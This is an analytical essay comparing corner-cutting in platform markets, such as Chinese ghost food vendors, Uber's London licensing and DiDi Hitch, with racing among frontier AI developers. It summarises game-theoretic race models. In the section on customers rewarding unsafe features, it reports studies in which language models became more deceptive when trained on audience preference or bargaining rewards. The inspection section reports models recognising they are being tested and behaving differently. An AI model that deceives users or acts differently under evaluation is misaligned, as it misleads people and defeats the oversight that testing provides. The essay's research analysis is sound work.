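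Corner-cutting is harder to tell from bad luck in AI releases. When PDD failed to check a licence, the forged number was in its own records. A developer that drops a test never learns what it would have shown, so there is no worrying result for a court to find later.

Business customers can find out more about what they are buying than diners can. A bank can test several models on thousands of its own questions before signing a contract, and keep counting errors afterwards. But it will mostly test for problems that could hurt the bank. It has little reason to check whether a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, and it probably lacks the expertise.

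### Who bears the harm

Askell and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If the software is biased, the defendant suffers, not the court that bought it. They add that some harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to pin on one company, and that others may be too large for any company or insurer to pay for.

Courts can take at most everything a company owns. This limit hardly matters in pizza delivery, but it could matter in AI. Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion could cause an accident that costs other people $5 trillion. A safeguard that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is then worth $50 billion to society but only $5 billion to the company's shareholders. If the safeguard costs $10 billion, a company that cares only about profit will skip it, even if courts work perfectly.

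But a large enough AI catastrophe could ruin every developer at once, whereas a Domino's driver who ran a red light put nobody at head office in danger. Askell and colleagues count such shared losses among the factors that make cooperation easier, along with trust between companies and having little to gain from cheating. Even AI developers who care only about profit therefore have a reason for restraint that delivery platforms never had. That reason is stronger the more likely they think a catastrophe is.

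### Do rivals copy each other's risks?

Inspection stations in Chile became more lenient when a competitor arrived, perhaps because each expected the other to be lenient. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studies similar behaviour in a simplified AI race game. It analyses the choices of 338 people who were recruited online and played in pairs.

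Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned the player more in each round, whatever the opponent did. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, for an expected length of nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

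The drawback of Unsafe was the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything that a winning or tied player had earned:

risk of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their hypotheses in advance, a practice that stops researchers from presenting a lucky pattern as a prediction. They expected players to choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people who took more risk in a separate gambling task to choose Unsafe more often. Both hypotheses failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often in the 60% and 90% groups, and the gambling task did not predict their choices. (The researchers added the 10% group later.)

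The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each earns 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one Unsafe move finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe move in nine rounds carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points if the opponent doesn't respond.

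When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that players tended to copy the opponent's last move. For a player who was tied in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

Players also seemed to take more risk when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and about a fifth in another (p = 0.113). Only the first result is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates instead suggest slightly more risk-taking by players who were ahead.

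The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on outsiders. Since both players' moves depended on earlier events in the race, the analysis does not establish that one player's move caused the other's.

Real developers also see less than these players, who always knew their opponent's last move. A developer knows a rival's launch date but usually not which tests the rival skipped, so it may take a shortcut because it wrongly believes the rival did. But players were more likely to switch to Safe when their opponent had chosen it, and developers could likewise copy safety measures they can see, such as a rival publishing a system card on launch day.

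### What the racing models predict

Economists and AI researchers have studied when profit-seeking companies would cut corners on safety. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model in which the value of finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If every company cuts safety spending to gain speed, they all keep about the same competitive positions, but their products are riskier.

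Askell and colleagues also give two reasons why an AI race might not end this way. Their argument depends on being first bringing at least a moderate advantage, but research on other industries suggests latecomers often do better because they can learn from the pioneer. Drug companies also gain from launching early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety, probably because regulation and lawsuits make failures expensive.

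In the 2016 model, each developer makes one decision and sticks to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. The firms can race at top speed or "pace", which means staying level with safety knowledge.

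Racing makes profits grow faster. The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two amounts of growth:

- growth that both firms lose if they pace together = (1 − g)(α − β)
- growth that one firm loses if it paces alone = (1 − g)α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers that profit.

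| Risk of disaster | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Low (below the first amount) | They race, and both prefer it |
| Middle (between the two) | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| High (above the second amount) | They pace, because constant racing no longer pays even against a rival that races |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1. They set the risk at 0.9, in the middle range. When the firms start level, each firm's future profits are worth 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, so both would be 16% better off pacing. Neither gains by slowing down alone, but a credible agreement could move them from racing to pacing. At low risk, no agreement between the firms would last, because either could earn more by racing.

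"Low" describes the risk to the firms' profits. A risk that is small compared with the profits from racing could still be terrible for the public, and then only an outside rule would slow the firms down. Faster safety research helps in the model because a firm that paces gives up less growth. But firms in the model know the true risk, while real executives have to guess it. If they guess too low, they may race when firms in the model would pace.

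### Where 18 months and 69 months come from

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how racing between AI companies affects the length of a "takeoff period" and the chance of catastrophe during it. The period begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. In this calculation, three racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same research effort for all three, at the level that maximises their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

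The first pair of figures is an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that:

- racing companies spend half of their computing power on making AI more capable
- they spend 5% on safety, whatever their rivals do
- total computing power doubles every six months
- the prize for commercial leadership is half of what the industry is worth at the end.

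Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies will spend exactly that half. At that strength, a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5. The calculation assumes that competition causes the speed and works out how much being first would then have to matter, so it can't establish that competition is the cause.

The contest has to matter a great deal. Gan expresses this as the cut in danger that a company demands before it will accept one more month of delay:

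cut demanded = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ the strength of the contest (0.075) and π the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). With three companies, the first term is 0.75% and the second 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Under a rule shared by all the companies, a 0.25% cut in danger would be enough to justify the delay, because all of the danger is counted and no company loses its place.

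The 69-month figure also depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. The common rule allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, which at first is close to a complete halt. But if computing power doubles every six months, it grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months, and 0.06% of it is then more than the companies' entire supply at the start. With slower growth, the period under the common rule might be far longer, or the share might be different.

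When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the common rule would allow 0.72% for research, and Gan's formula for arrival dates gives about 48 months rather than 69. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, makes companies choose the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed race.

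The comparison between one careful company and a common rule may be more useful than the dates. In this model, if one of the three companies slows to the common pace, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

### Businesses that build on another company's model

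Ghost vendors took orders for cakes and passed them to bakers nobody had checked. In a similar chain, an AI developer sells access to a model, another business adapts it, and the customer sees only that business's chatbot. The developer's safety evaluation covers the model it released, but not every version other businesses make from it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this chain with one model provider and several competing businesses. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. An accident costs the agency money through fines or a damaged reputation, but the provider is not liable.

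Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, which help an agency take customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry they have only moved from one company to another. The difference depends on the number of agencies, m, and on how similar their services are, γ, on a scale from 0 to 1:

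agency's gain from lower costs ÷ industry's gain = (2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

With five agencies and a γ of 0.5, an agency gains about 2.3 times as much as the industry does. "Too much" safety here means more than maximizes the industry's profit. When Tsoy also counts what consumers gain from the agencies' services, these five agencies spend slightly too little on safety. That standard still leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

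The result also doesn't mean that more competitors always bring more safety. In the same example, going from two agencies to five cuts each agency's gain from lower costs by about a third, because each earns less. Under the quality-spending rule, thin margins can similarly weaken the incentive to spend on quality.

The provider, by contrast, may spend too little on safety training, because the training helps every agency at once but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more, but each one bargains alone. Tsoy's main model has a single provider, so it leaves out any race between frontier developers. It also covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

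A travel agency differs from a ghost vendor mainly in that it trades under its own name and will still need customers next year. A business that can close one app and open another under a new name is more like a ghost vendor. The comparison may also fit the software tools that AI agents choose for themselves from online listings, because an agent that relies on a listing is in much the same position as the customer who relied on a cake shop's photographs. *Toolflation* (2026) describes AI sellers that distorted such listings without being told to.

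### When customers reward the unsafe feature

ChatGPT's flattering update showed that users can prefer a worse model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this happens more generally when a model learns from what its audience likes. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

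The training worked like this:

1. The model wrote two versions of a message from the same facts.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by another AI model, compared the versions, explained their thoughts and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of them preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.
4. Another AI model checked new messages for false claims and other problems.

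The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
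| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model invented a silicone case for a watch. In a post about a bombing, it overstated the death toll as 80 instead of 78. Populist language in the campaign messages also rose, from about 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

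The percentages in the paper's summary sound more dramatic. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The summary pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method, and its election figures combine results from different models. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media and the 7.5% gain in engagement do come from the same model and training method, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

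Competition may not explain all of the increase. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive while winning almost no extra customers, so the training itself may have made the model more likely to misstate facts. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the effect of training from that of competition. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average.

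Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which supports the claim that the training made the pitches more persuasive. This result does not establish that real customers would keep rewarding deception, because someone who receives a watch case made of the wrong material can return it and leave a bad review. Voters and news readers don't receive a product they can check against what they were told, so false claims may survive longer in politics and news.

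Later experiments support the general idea but do not repeat El and Zou's test. In the closest one, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), researchers trained AI agents to get the best deal for themselves in bargaining, and the agents became more deceptive even though nobody rewarded deception directly. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) lists several other studies in which AI agents behaved worse once honesty was no longer to their advantage.

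Two further results are less clear. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no statistically clear change in deception after brief training with rewards. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid against each other for work. They lied more when explicitly permitted to deceive, but the more successful models then won 66% of the time, compared with 80% when the instructions did not mention deception. Deception therefore doesn't always help agents win, even in a simulated market.

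The mechanism still carries over, because OpenAI's experience with user ratings supports it outside the laboratory. It applies most clearly to flattery, persuasion and a willingness to answer anything. Few customers want a model that escapes its developer's control, but many want abilities that make a loss of control more dangerous, such as working alone for days or finding flaws in software.

### Hiding problems from inspectors

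PDD's staff withheld data and shoved officers, and Cruise sent a federal agency a false report. AI developers have a motive to hide things from rivals as well as from officials. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that can develop its technology in secret for a while before deploying it. If the firm breaks an agreement to pace, it builds up a lead before its rival can react. At middling levels of risk, pacing survives only if the period of secrecy is short enough, so secrecy can destroy an agreement that both firms would like to keep.

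Direct evidence of such behaviour is much weaker for AI than for platforms, partly because AI developers have had few inspectors to deceive. A company that dislikes scrutiny can give outside testers less time or access instead of hiding a document. Where no rule requires a system card, it can choose not to publish one. Some companies have also volunteered bad news, as OpenAI did when it told METR about GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour.

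AI inspections have a problem that kitchen inspections don't, because a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6 often mentioned that Apollo Research was testing it. A model could therefore pass an inspection it would otherwise fail, even if no one at the company intended to deceive the inspector.

### Where AI differs from platforms

Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, compared with 67,604 ghost vendors. A regulator with enough staff could examine every major release, and a few companies can reach an agreement more easily than thousands of sellers can. But having few competitors doesn't prevent a race. In Chile, most of the rise in pass rates came when a second inspection firm entered a town. Gan's calculation suggests that the number of companies still matters. Two racing companies take about 28 months and run a 53% risk of catastrophe,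 while four take about 15 months and run an 81% risk. These figures assume that each company's share of the danger shrinks as others join. If every new company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, each may race less hard as more join, though the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

A developer can also correct a hosted model, one that runs on its own servers, for every customer at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering update. A delivery platform can remove a listing just as quickly, but it can't clean thousands of kitchens overnight. Quick correction limits the damage from problems that people notice, although Waymo's repeated recalls show that an update can fail. But a manager who expects to fix any fault within days has less reason to delay a launch by a month.

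Nobody can recall open weights after release, but a company that hosts a model can still restrict how it is trained. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election content through the company's service, its system rejected the job. They needed no such approval to train Qwen and Llama, whose weights are open, on election content. El and Zou found no similar restriction on training the OpenAI model for sales or social media, but OpenAI could add one at any time.

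Gan's conclusion about openness looks like the opposite, but it concerns sharing new findings among the companies in the race, not giving everyone a finished model. If all companies published their research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan also warns that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

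Rivalry between states is harder to compare with the platform cases. China's regulator could fine all seven platforms, and California could suspend any driverless-taxi company on its roads. No government has such authority over both American and Chinese AI developers. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so strict national rules might lead governments to compete for these companies by offering weaker rules. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to US-Chinese competition. If so, the two countries could restrain each other without a world regulator, but only if both thought the danger was high enough and each could see what the other was developing.

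AI releases differ from platform markets most in how people learn from mistakes. Some AI harms resemble the platform cases. Grok's images and ChatGPT's flattery caused public scandals, and the companies changed their products within weeks. Companies can correct mistakes this way only if the harm is visible, small enough to survive and early enough to leave time for a response. Askell and colleagues argue that waiting for failures is a poor strategy when a failure could be irreversible.

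Regulators could have very little time to act. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger in an 18-month race falls in the last three months, when AI is improving fastest. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise after a crash on a public street. China's regulators took nine months to issue a fine after a complaint about one cake.

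## Which fixes held in platform markets after the scandal?

London's short, renewable licences for Uber have the best record of any fix in these markets. They stayed in force, applied to Uber's rivals too, and made Uber fix a specific fault, but nobody has shown that fewer passengers were harmed. China's new food-delivery rules are too recent to judge, and the best-known evidence that public hygiene grades prevent illness did not hold up when it was re-examined.

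### China's new duties for delivery platforms

Until April 2026, Chinese regulators treated all the ghost vendors they found on a platform as a single violation, with a maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, according to People's Daily's *电子证照如何守护外卖食品安全* (2026). A platform that already had one ghost vendor therefore risked almost nothing by hosting more. In April, regulators fined the platforms for each shop instead, and the fines averaged about 53,000 yuan per ghost vendor. At that rate, a platform with 1,000 ghost vendors would be fined about 53 million yuan, compared with at most 200,000 under the old approach.

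The regulator says it will apply the same standard in future cases. It also has new duties to enforce under Order 123, which took effect on June 1, 2026. A restaurant that sells online must now have a physical shop, and its address and menu must match its licence. It may not outsource the cooking, and its listing must say if customers can't eat there. Platforms must register sellers under their real names, recheck their details at least every six months, and use software to look for suspicious sellers. When they find a violation, they must act, for example by moving the shop down the search results or closing its account.

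In *新规之后，整治“幽灵外卖”再亮剑* (2026), several customers told China Youth Daily that their meals were already arriving with seals on the packaging and that they had seen the new "no dine-in" labels. But the newspaper also found shops with that label whose photographs still showed tables and chairs. Labels are easy to add, and apparently nobody had checked these against the photographs.

Two months later, the regulator surveyed the platforms and still found ghost vendors. It blamed the platforms for not checking sellers' documents properly, the same failure it had punished in April. A record fine and a new rule had not solved the problem. They may have reduced it a lot, but the regulator did not say how many ghost vendors it found, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

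### Licences that come from the state

The weak point was that vendors supplied their own proof. A vendor uploaded a picture of a licence, and the platform's staff or software decided whether it looked genuine. In late July the regulator began promoting a system that takes the picture out of the vendor's hands:

1. The vendor applies to join a platform and enters its business details.
2. The platform compares these with the state's register, and the system automatically blocks an application that does not match.
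3. The owner named on the licence scans their face with a phone to authorise the platform to use it.
4. The register sends the electronic licence directly to the platform, which displays it with a watermark showing the platform's name and the time of the check.
5. Once orders begin, the platform can compare three locations: the address on the licence, the kitchen address the vendor gave, and the place where riders actually collect the food.

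A forged licence should fail at the second step and a stolen one at the third. The three-way match is meant to catch resale. If a cake shop is licensed at an address in the north of the city but riders keep collecting its cakes from a flat in the south, the platform should notice.

Determined vendors could still get past these checks. An owner who rents out a licence can also agree to scan their face. A ghost vendor could have the baker bring cakes to the licensed address first, or use a courier from outside the platform to hide the real pick-up point. Both methods cost more than a forged picture, and the extra cost may make a business with 53 orders unprofitable. The checks also don't show whether a properly licensed kitchen is clean.

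Access to the electronic licences makes a platform's negligence much easier to prove. The April findings were only that the platforms "knew or should have known" about the reselling of orders. Sun Huichuan, the regulator's food safety director, said that if a platform with access to the electronic licences still failed to check properly, it would be breaking the law knowingly.

Shanghai introduced the system first, on May 26, after about a month of development. By July 31, Taobao Flash Buy was displaying electronic licences for more than 64,000 existing sellers in the city, Meituan for more than 60,000 and JD.com for more than 35,000. Many restaurants use all three apps, so these figures overlap. In mid-August Legal Daily's *为“幽灵外卖”构建起“电子围栏”* (2026) still described the system as a pilot. The regulator planned to encourage other provinces to try it when they were ready, then introduce it in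 stages.

No figures published since August seem to show how many ghost vendors the checks have caught or kept out. Inspectors could find out with the method they used to build the original case: ordering a few hundred cakes in Shanghai and in a similar city without the system, then tracing each one to its kitchen.

No one has seen how the platforms behave under Order 123 during a price war, because it took effect as subsidies were falling. The electronic checks are more likely to last than a duty to inspect documents carefully. A manager who wants to add restaurants faster can tell staff to spend less time on each licence, but gains little by switching off an automatic check that takes seconds. That advantage depends on the register covering every city and on platforms blocking sellers who haven't completed the check.

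### Limits on subsidies

On June 17, 2026, the regulator published ten draft rules on food-delivery subsidies. They would ban platforms from using large, long-running subsidies to restrict competition, from making restaurants join or pay for promotions, and from selling below cost. Platforms would also have to publish information before and after each campaign, as Xu (2026) reports in *China proposes ban on ‘irrational’ food-delivery subsidies to end price wars*. This would include the source and amount of the funding, according to the state broadcaster CCTV in *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026).

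Public comment closed on July 17, and the regulator said it would revise the draft and issue it soon. It does not seem to have issued a final version by the end of November. Meanwhile, officials have had other ways to restrain the platforms, including a special inspection campaign against price wars due to run until December, according to AsiaOne's *China issues draft rules on food delivery subsidy* (2026).

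The price war was already fading when the draft appeared. Meituan's core local business, which includes food delivery, lost 14.1 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, 10 billion in the fourth and only 2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, then made a profit of 5.7 billion in the second. *有红包才下单的人，美团想放弃你们了* (Huxiu, 2026) attributes the recovery partly to regulators restraining subsidies and partly to Meituan's decision to stop chasing customers who order only when they have a coupon. The official investigation that began in January may have helped, but the companies also had a strong reason to end the price war themselves. CCTV puts the profit they lost in 2025 at about 173 billion yuan, as much as the whole industry earned in five years at its peak.

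Subsidies have not returned to normal, either. In August managers at Meituan, the market leader, said that subsidies were still higher relative to sales than in 2024 and would take several more quarters to normalise, according to Wallstreetcn's *“竞争格局缓和”下的美团* (2026). In November the company made its fourth-quarter forecast conditional on rivals continuing to compete rationally, 每日经济新闻 reports.

Limiting subsidies may make food safer. A People's Daily commentary, *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为 对"卷补贴"说不* (2026), argues that price and quality spiral down together when customers buy only at a discount. The restaurant may also have to fund most of that discount. In one promotion that Beijing's regulator described, the restaurant contributed 6 yuan and the platform as little as 1 yuan. A restaurant in that position will look for savings, and the economist Zhang Jun told CCTV that it will find them in its food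 and service. If that is right, the ban on forcing restaurants to take part in promotions matters more for safety than the ban on large subsidies.

### Do the subsidy rules protect incumbents?

A new platform has few restaurants and few customers, and discounts are the obvious way to attract both. JD.com used them to take a substantial share of the market from Meituan and Ele.me in less than a year. A rule against large, long-running subsidies could therefore protect whichever company is already ahead. Zhang and Song describe the campaign against involution as anti-competitive for this reason.

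The objection is stronger because, under one clause in the draft, platforms should pay for subsidies from their own operating profits or other lawful funds, and should not use an advantage in capital to compete unfairly. An established platform can use its operating profits from food delivery, but a start-up has only its investors' money. That money is lawful too, so the clause might still let start-ups offer subsidies, but a company planning to enter the market would have to guess how officials would interpret it.

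Supporters predict the opposite. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst quoted by Yin, says that platforms used subsidies to squeeze smaller competitors, so a limit would protect them. Both effects are possible. The biggest spenders in 2025 were all giants, and a small local delivery service could not have matched them. But JD.com could challenge Meituan only because it was a giant with money from another business.

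Meituan, Alibaba and JD.com all publicly supported the draft on the day it came out, according to The Paper's *国家规范外卖平台补贴行为，美团、淘宝闪购、京东外卖：坚决拥护* (2026). Meituan's support fits the idea that the rules favour the leader, but support from JD.com, the newcomer, does not. Both statements are weak evidence, because all three companies had just paid large fines to the same regulator and were losing money in a contest that none could safely quit on its own.

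Meituan's share of orders rose in the second quarter of 2026 as subsidies fell. This could be because the rules protect the incumbent or because Meituan has the better service. Whether any new company enters Chinese food delivery in the next few years would be a clearer sign. Nobody has reported whether food became safer as the subsidies shrank, so the case for the rules as a safety measure rests on the theory that restaurants stop cutting quality when they stop paying for coupons.

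### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Los Angeles County tried to show customers the quality that had been hidden from them. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within about two months the county introduced grade cards, which restaurants display near the entrance. An inspector scores each kitchen out of 100, and 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C.

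The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the results in a 2003 paper that became a standard example of how disclosure can improve quality. Inspection scores rose after the cards appeared, and restaurants' revenue began to depend on their grades. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. If the effect was real, customers had used the grades to choose cleaner restaurants, and competition had made restaurants safer.

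The comparison worked like this:

effect of grading = change in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that hit the whole state, such as a hot summer, but not of something that happened only around Los Angeles. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader published a new analysis with more years of hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report to health officials. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began.

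That could mislead. Suppose Los Angeles normally has 100 admissions a month, the outbreak raises this to 125, and it returns to 100 when the outbreak ends, while admissions elsewhere stay the same. The formula would then give a 20% fall after grading began, even if the cards had no effect.

Ho and colleagues tested this explanation by treating other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades at the same time, though none had changed how it graded restaurants. The method found the same apparent benefit there, so the grades are unlikely to have produced it in Los Angeles. With the better data and methods, the effect disappeared.

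The cards may still be useful. Most people with food poisoning never go to hospital, and many catch it at home, so even a worthwhile improvement in restaurants might be hard to see in hospital figures. Customers may also value a clean kitchen whether or not it keeps them out of hospital. But we no longer have the main reason to believe that grading made people healthier, which was a 20% fall in admissions.

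The higher inspection scores are also less reassuring than they look. After grading began, many scores in Los Angeles clustered just above the 90 points needed for an A. Some restaurants may have cleaned up only enough to get an A. Some inspectors may also have hesitated to deny an owner an A over a single point, a milder version of the leniency that competition produced among car inspectors. In earlier work, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades did little to help customers choose between them.

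Los Angeles has kept its restaurant grade cards for more than 25 years, and restaurants have competed fiercely throughout. The cards pass the first two tests more easily than almost any other fix here, but they still have not passed the third.

### London made Uber reapply

A private-hire company in London must prove to the city's transport authority, Transport for London (TfL), that it is "fit and proper" to hold a licence. In September 2017 TfL decided that Uber was not. Its reasons included how Uber reported serious crimes and how it obtained drivers' criminal-record and medical checks. A police inspector had complained to TfL that Uber failed to tell the police about a driver accused of a sexual assault, who then attacked another passenger.

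Uber appealed and could keep operating during the appeal. By the time the case reached a magistrate in June 2018, Uber had changed its managers in Britain, agreed to report serious incidents to the police and accepted that TfL's decision had been right when TfL made it. The magistrate gave Uber a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years, with conditions that included regular reports from an independent reviewer.

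The short licence term soon forced a second examination, which found a new problem. A change to Uber's systems had let people upload their own photographs to other drivers' accounts. Passengers who checked the photograph in the app would see that it matched the person at the wheel, although the licensed driver was somebody else. TfL counted at least 14,000 such trips, all uninsured. At least one of these drivers had previously lost their licence. Another fault had let drivers Uber had suspended or dismissed open new accounts.

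TfL gave Uber only a two-month extension in September 2019 and refused it a new licence that November. Uber again appealed and kept operating. In 2020 Uber introduced a check in which drivers photograph themselves and software or a person compares the photo with the one on file. That September a magistrate found the company fit and proper "despite its historical failings" and granted it an 18-month licence. In March 2022 TfL itself granted Uber a licence for two and a half years.

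| Date | Decision | Length of licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | TfL refuses | None |
| June 2018 | Magistrate grants on appeal | 15 months |
| September 2019 | TfL extends | 2 months |
| November 2019 | TfL refuses | None |
| September 2020 | Magistrate grants on appeal | 18 months |
| March 2022 | TfL grants | 30 months |

TfL's licensing worked better than the American settlements over Uber's background checks, which cost the company money but let it keep screening drivers the same way. In London, Uber had to show that it had fixed a particular fault, and had to do so again a year or two later. TfL did not need to prove that the impostors had harmed anyone. Losing the licence would have shut Uber out of one of its largest markets, so the threat did not depend on the size of a fine.

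TfL continued to enforce its licensing rules as competition increased. By early 2020 Bolt and Ola were both recruiting drivers in London. That October, TfL refused Ola a new licence after finding that unlicensed drivers and vehicles had carried out more than 1,000 trips. This gave careful companies some assurance that a rival could not save money indefinitely by skipping the same checks. But Ola's failure also shows that TfL's action against Uber had not persuaded every competitor to check its drivers properly.

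Appeals weakened TfL's refusals to license Uber, because the magistrates judged whether Uber was fit at the time of the hearing, many months after TfL's decision. A company could therefore wait until it lost its licence, fix the faults and win the licence back on appeal, operating throughout. The faults still get fixed, but managers have less reason to find problems early. California's suspension of Cruise's driverless taxis, by contrast, took effect immediately.

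The identity check can also harm drivers. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber's food-delivery service in Britain, lost access to the app after failed face checks and alleged that the software discriminated by race. Uber settled the case in 2024 without accepting fault. If a check mistakenly rejects honest drivers, a company under pressure to recruit more drivers has a defensible reason to loosen it.

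Far fewer impostors probably drive for Uber in London now, because the method they used no longer works. The effect on assaults is unknown. To measure it, TfL would need to compare reported offences per trip across operators and over several years, and allow for Uber having started to report more incidents to the police.

### Closing DiDi Hitch and opening it again

DiDi suspended Hitch three days after the August 2018 murder and kept it closed for almost 15 months. The closure was the most effective fix in the narrow sense that no Hitch driver could attack a passenger while it lasted, but people still wanted cheap shared rides. Dida, a smaller company that had offered them for years, became the market leader, and the bicycle-sharing company Hello started a similar service in early 2019. Some passengers moved from DiDi to a rival whose safety record was no better known.

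In November 2019 DiDi began to bring Hitch back in a few cities, saying it had changed more than 300 features. Drivers now had to pass a face check, and passengers could share their route with a contact. DiDi had also removed the personal tags that had made the service feel like a dating app. These changes addressed the earlier failures more directly than a stricter criminal-record check would have.

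The first version of the relaunch also included a curfew that let men use Hitch until 11 p.m. but women only until 8 p.m. Many people objected that DiDi was restricting the likely victims instead of the likely attackers, and within a day or so the company set the limit at 8 p.m. for everyone. Neither this curfew nor the night-time rule of 2018 would have prevented the August murder.

DiDi later extended the service to many more cities and relaxed some limits on hours and distance. This may have been reasonable if the new checks worked and the early restrictions were only a precaution. But DiDi was also trying to win back customers from Dida and Hello, and outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered more. DiDi had reportedly reversed safety measures once before, in 2018.

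There seem to be no public figures comparing assaults per Hitch trip before and after the closure. The absence of another case as notorious as the two in 2018 is mildly encouraging but proves little, because murders were so rare even before the closure that several years without one could happen by chance. Complaints of harassment are far more common, so a change in their rate would show up much sooner. DiDi would have to publish how many complaints it received, how many trips it ran, and how quickly it acted.

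### Who is responsible for what a marketplace sells?

A seller that ships dangerous goods from another country may disappear before anyone can sue it, so one answer is to make the marketplace responsible. In July 2021, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) brought a case against Amazon over goods that independent sellers had stored in its warehouses. The goods included 24,000 carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm, nearly 400,000 hair dryers without protection against electric shock in water, and children's sleepwear that violated flammability rules.

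A carbon monoxide detector is an extreme example of hidden quality, because a working one is silent almost every day, just like a broken one. Reviews are little help, because a customer can give five stars for fast delivery without learning that the alarm would not have sounded. The CPSC found the fault by testing the detectors.

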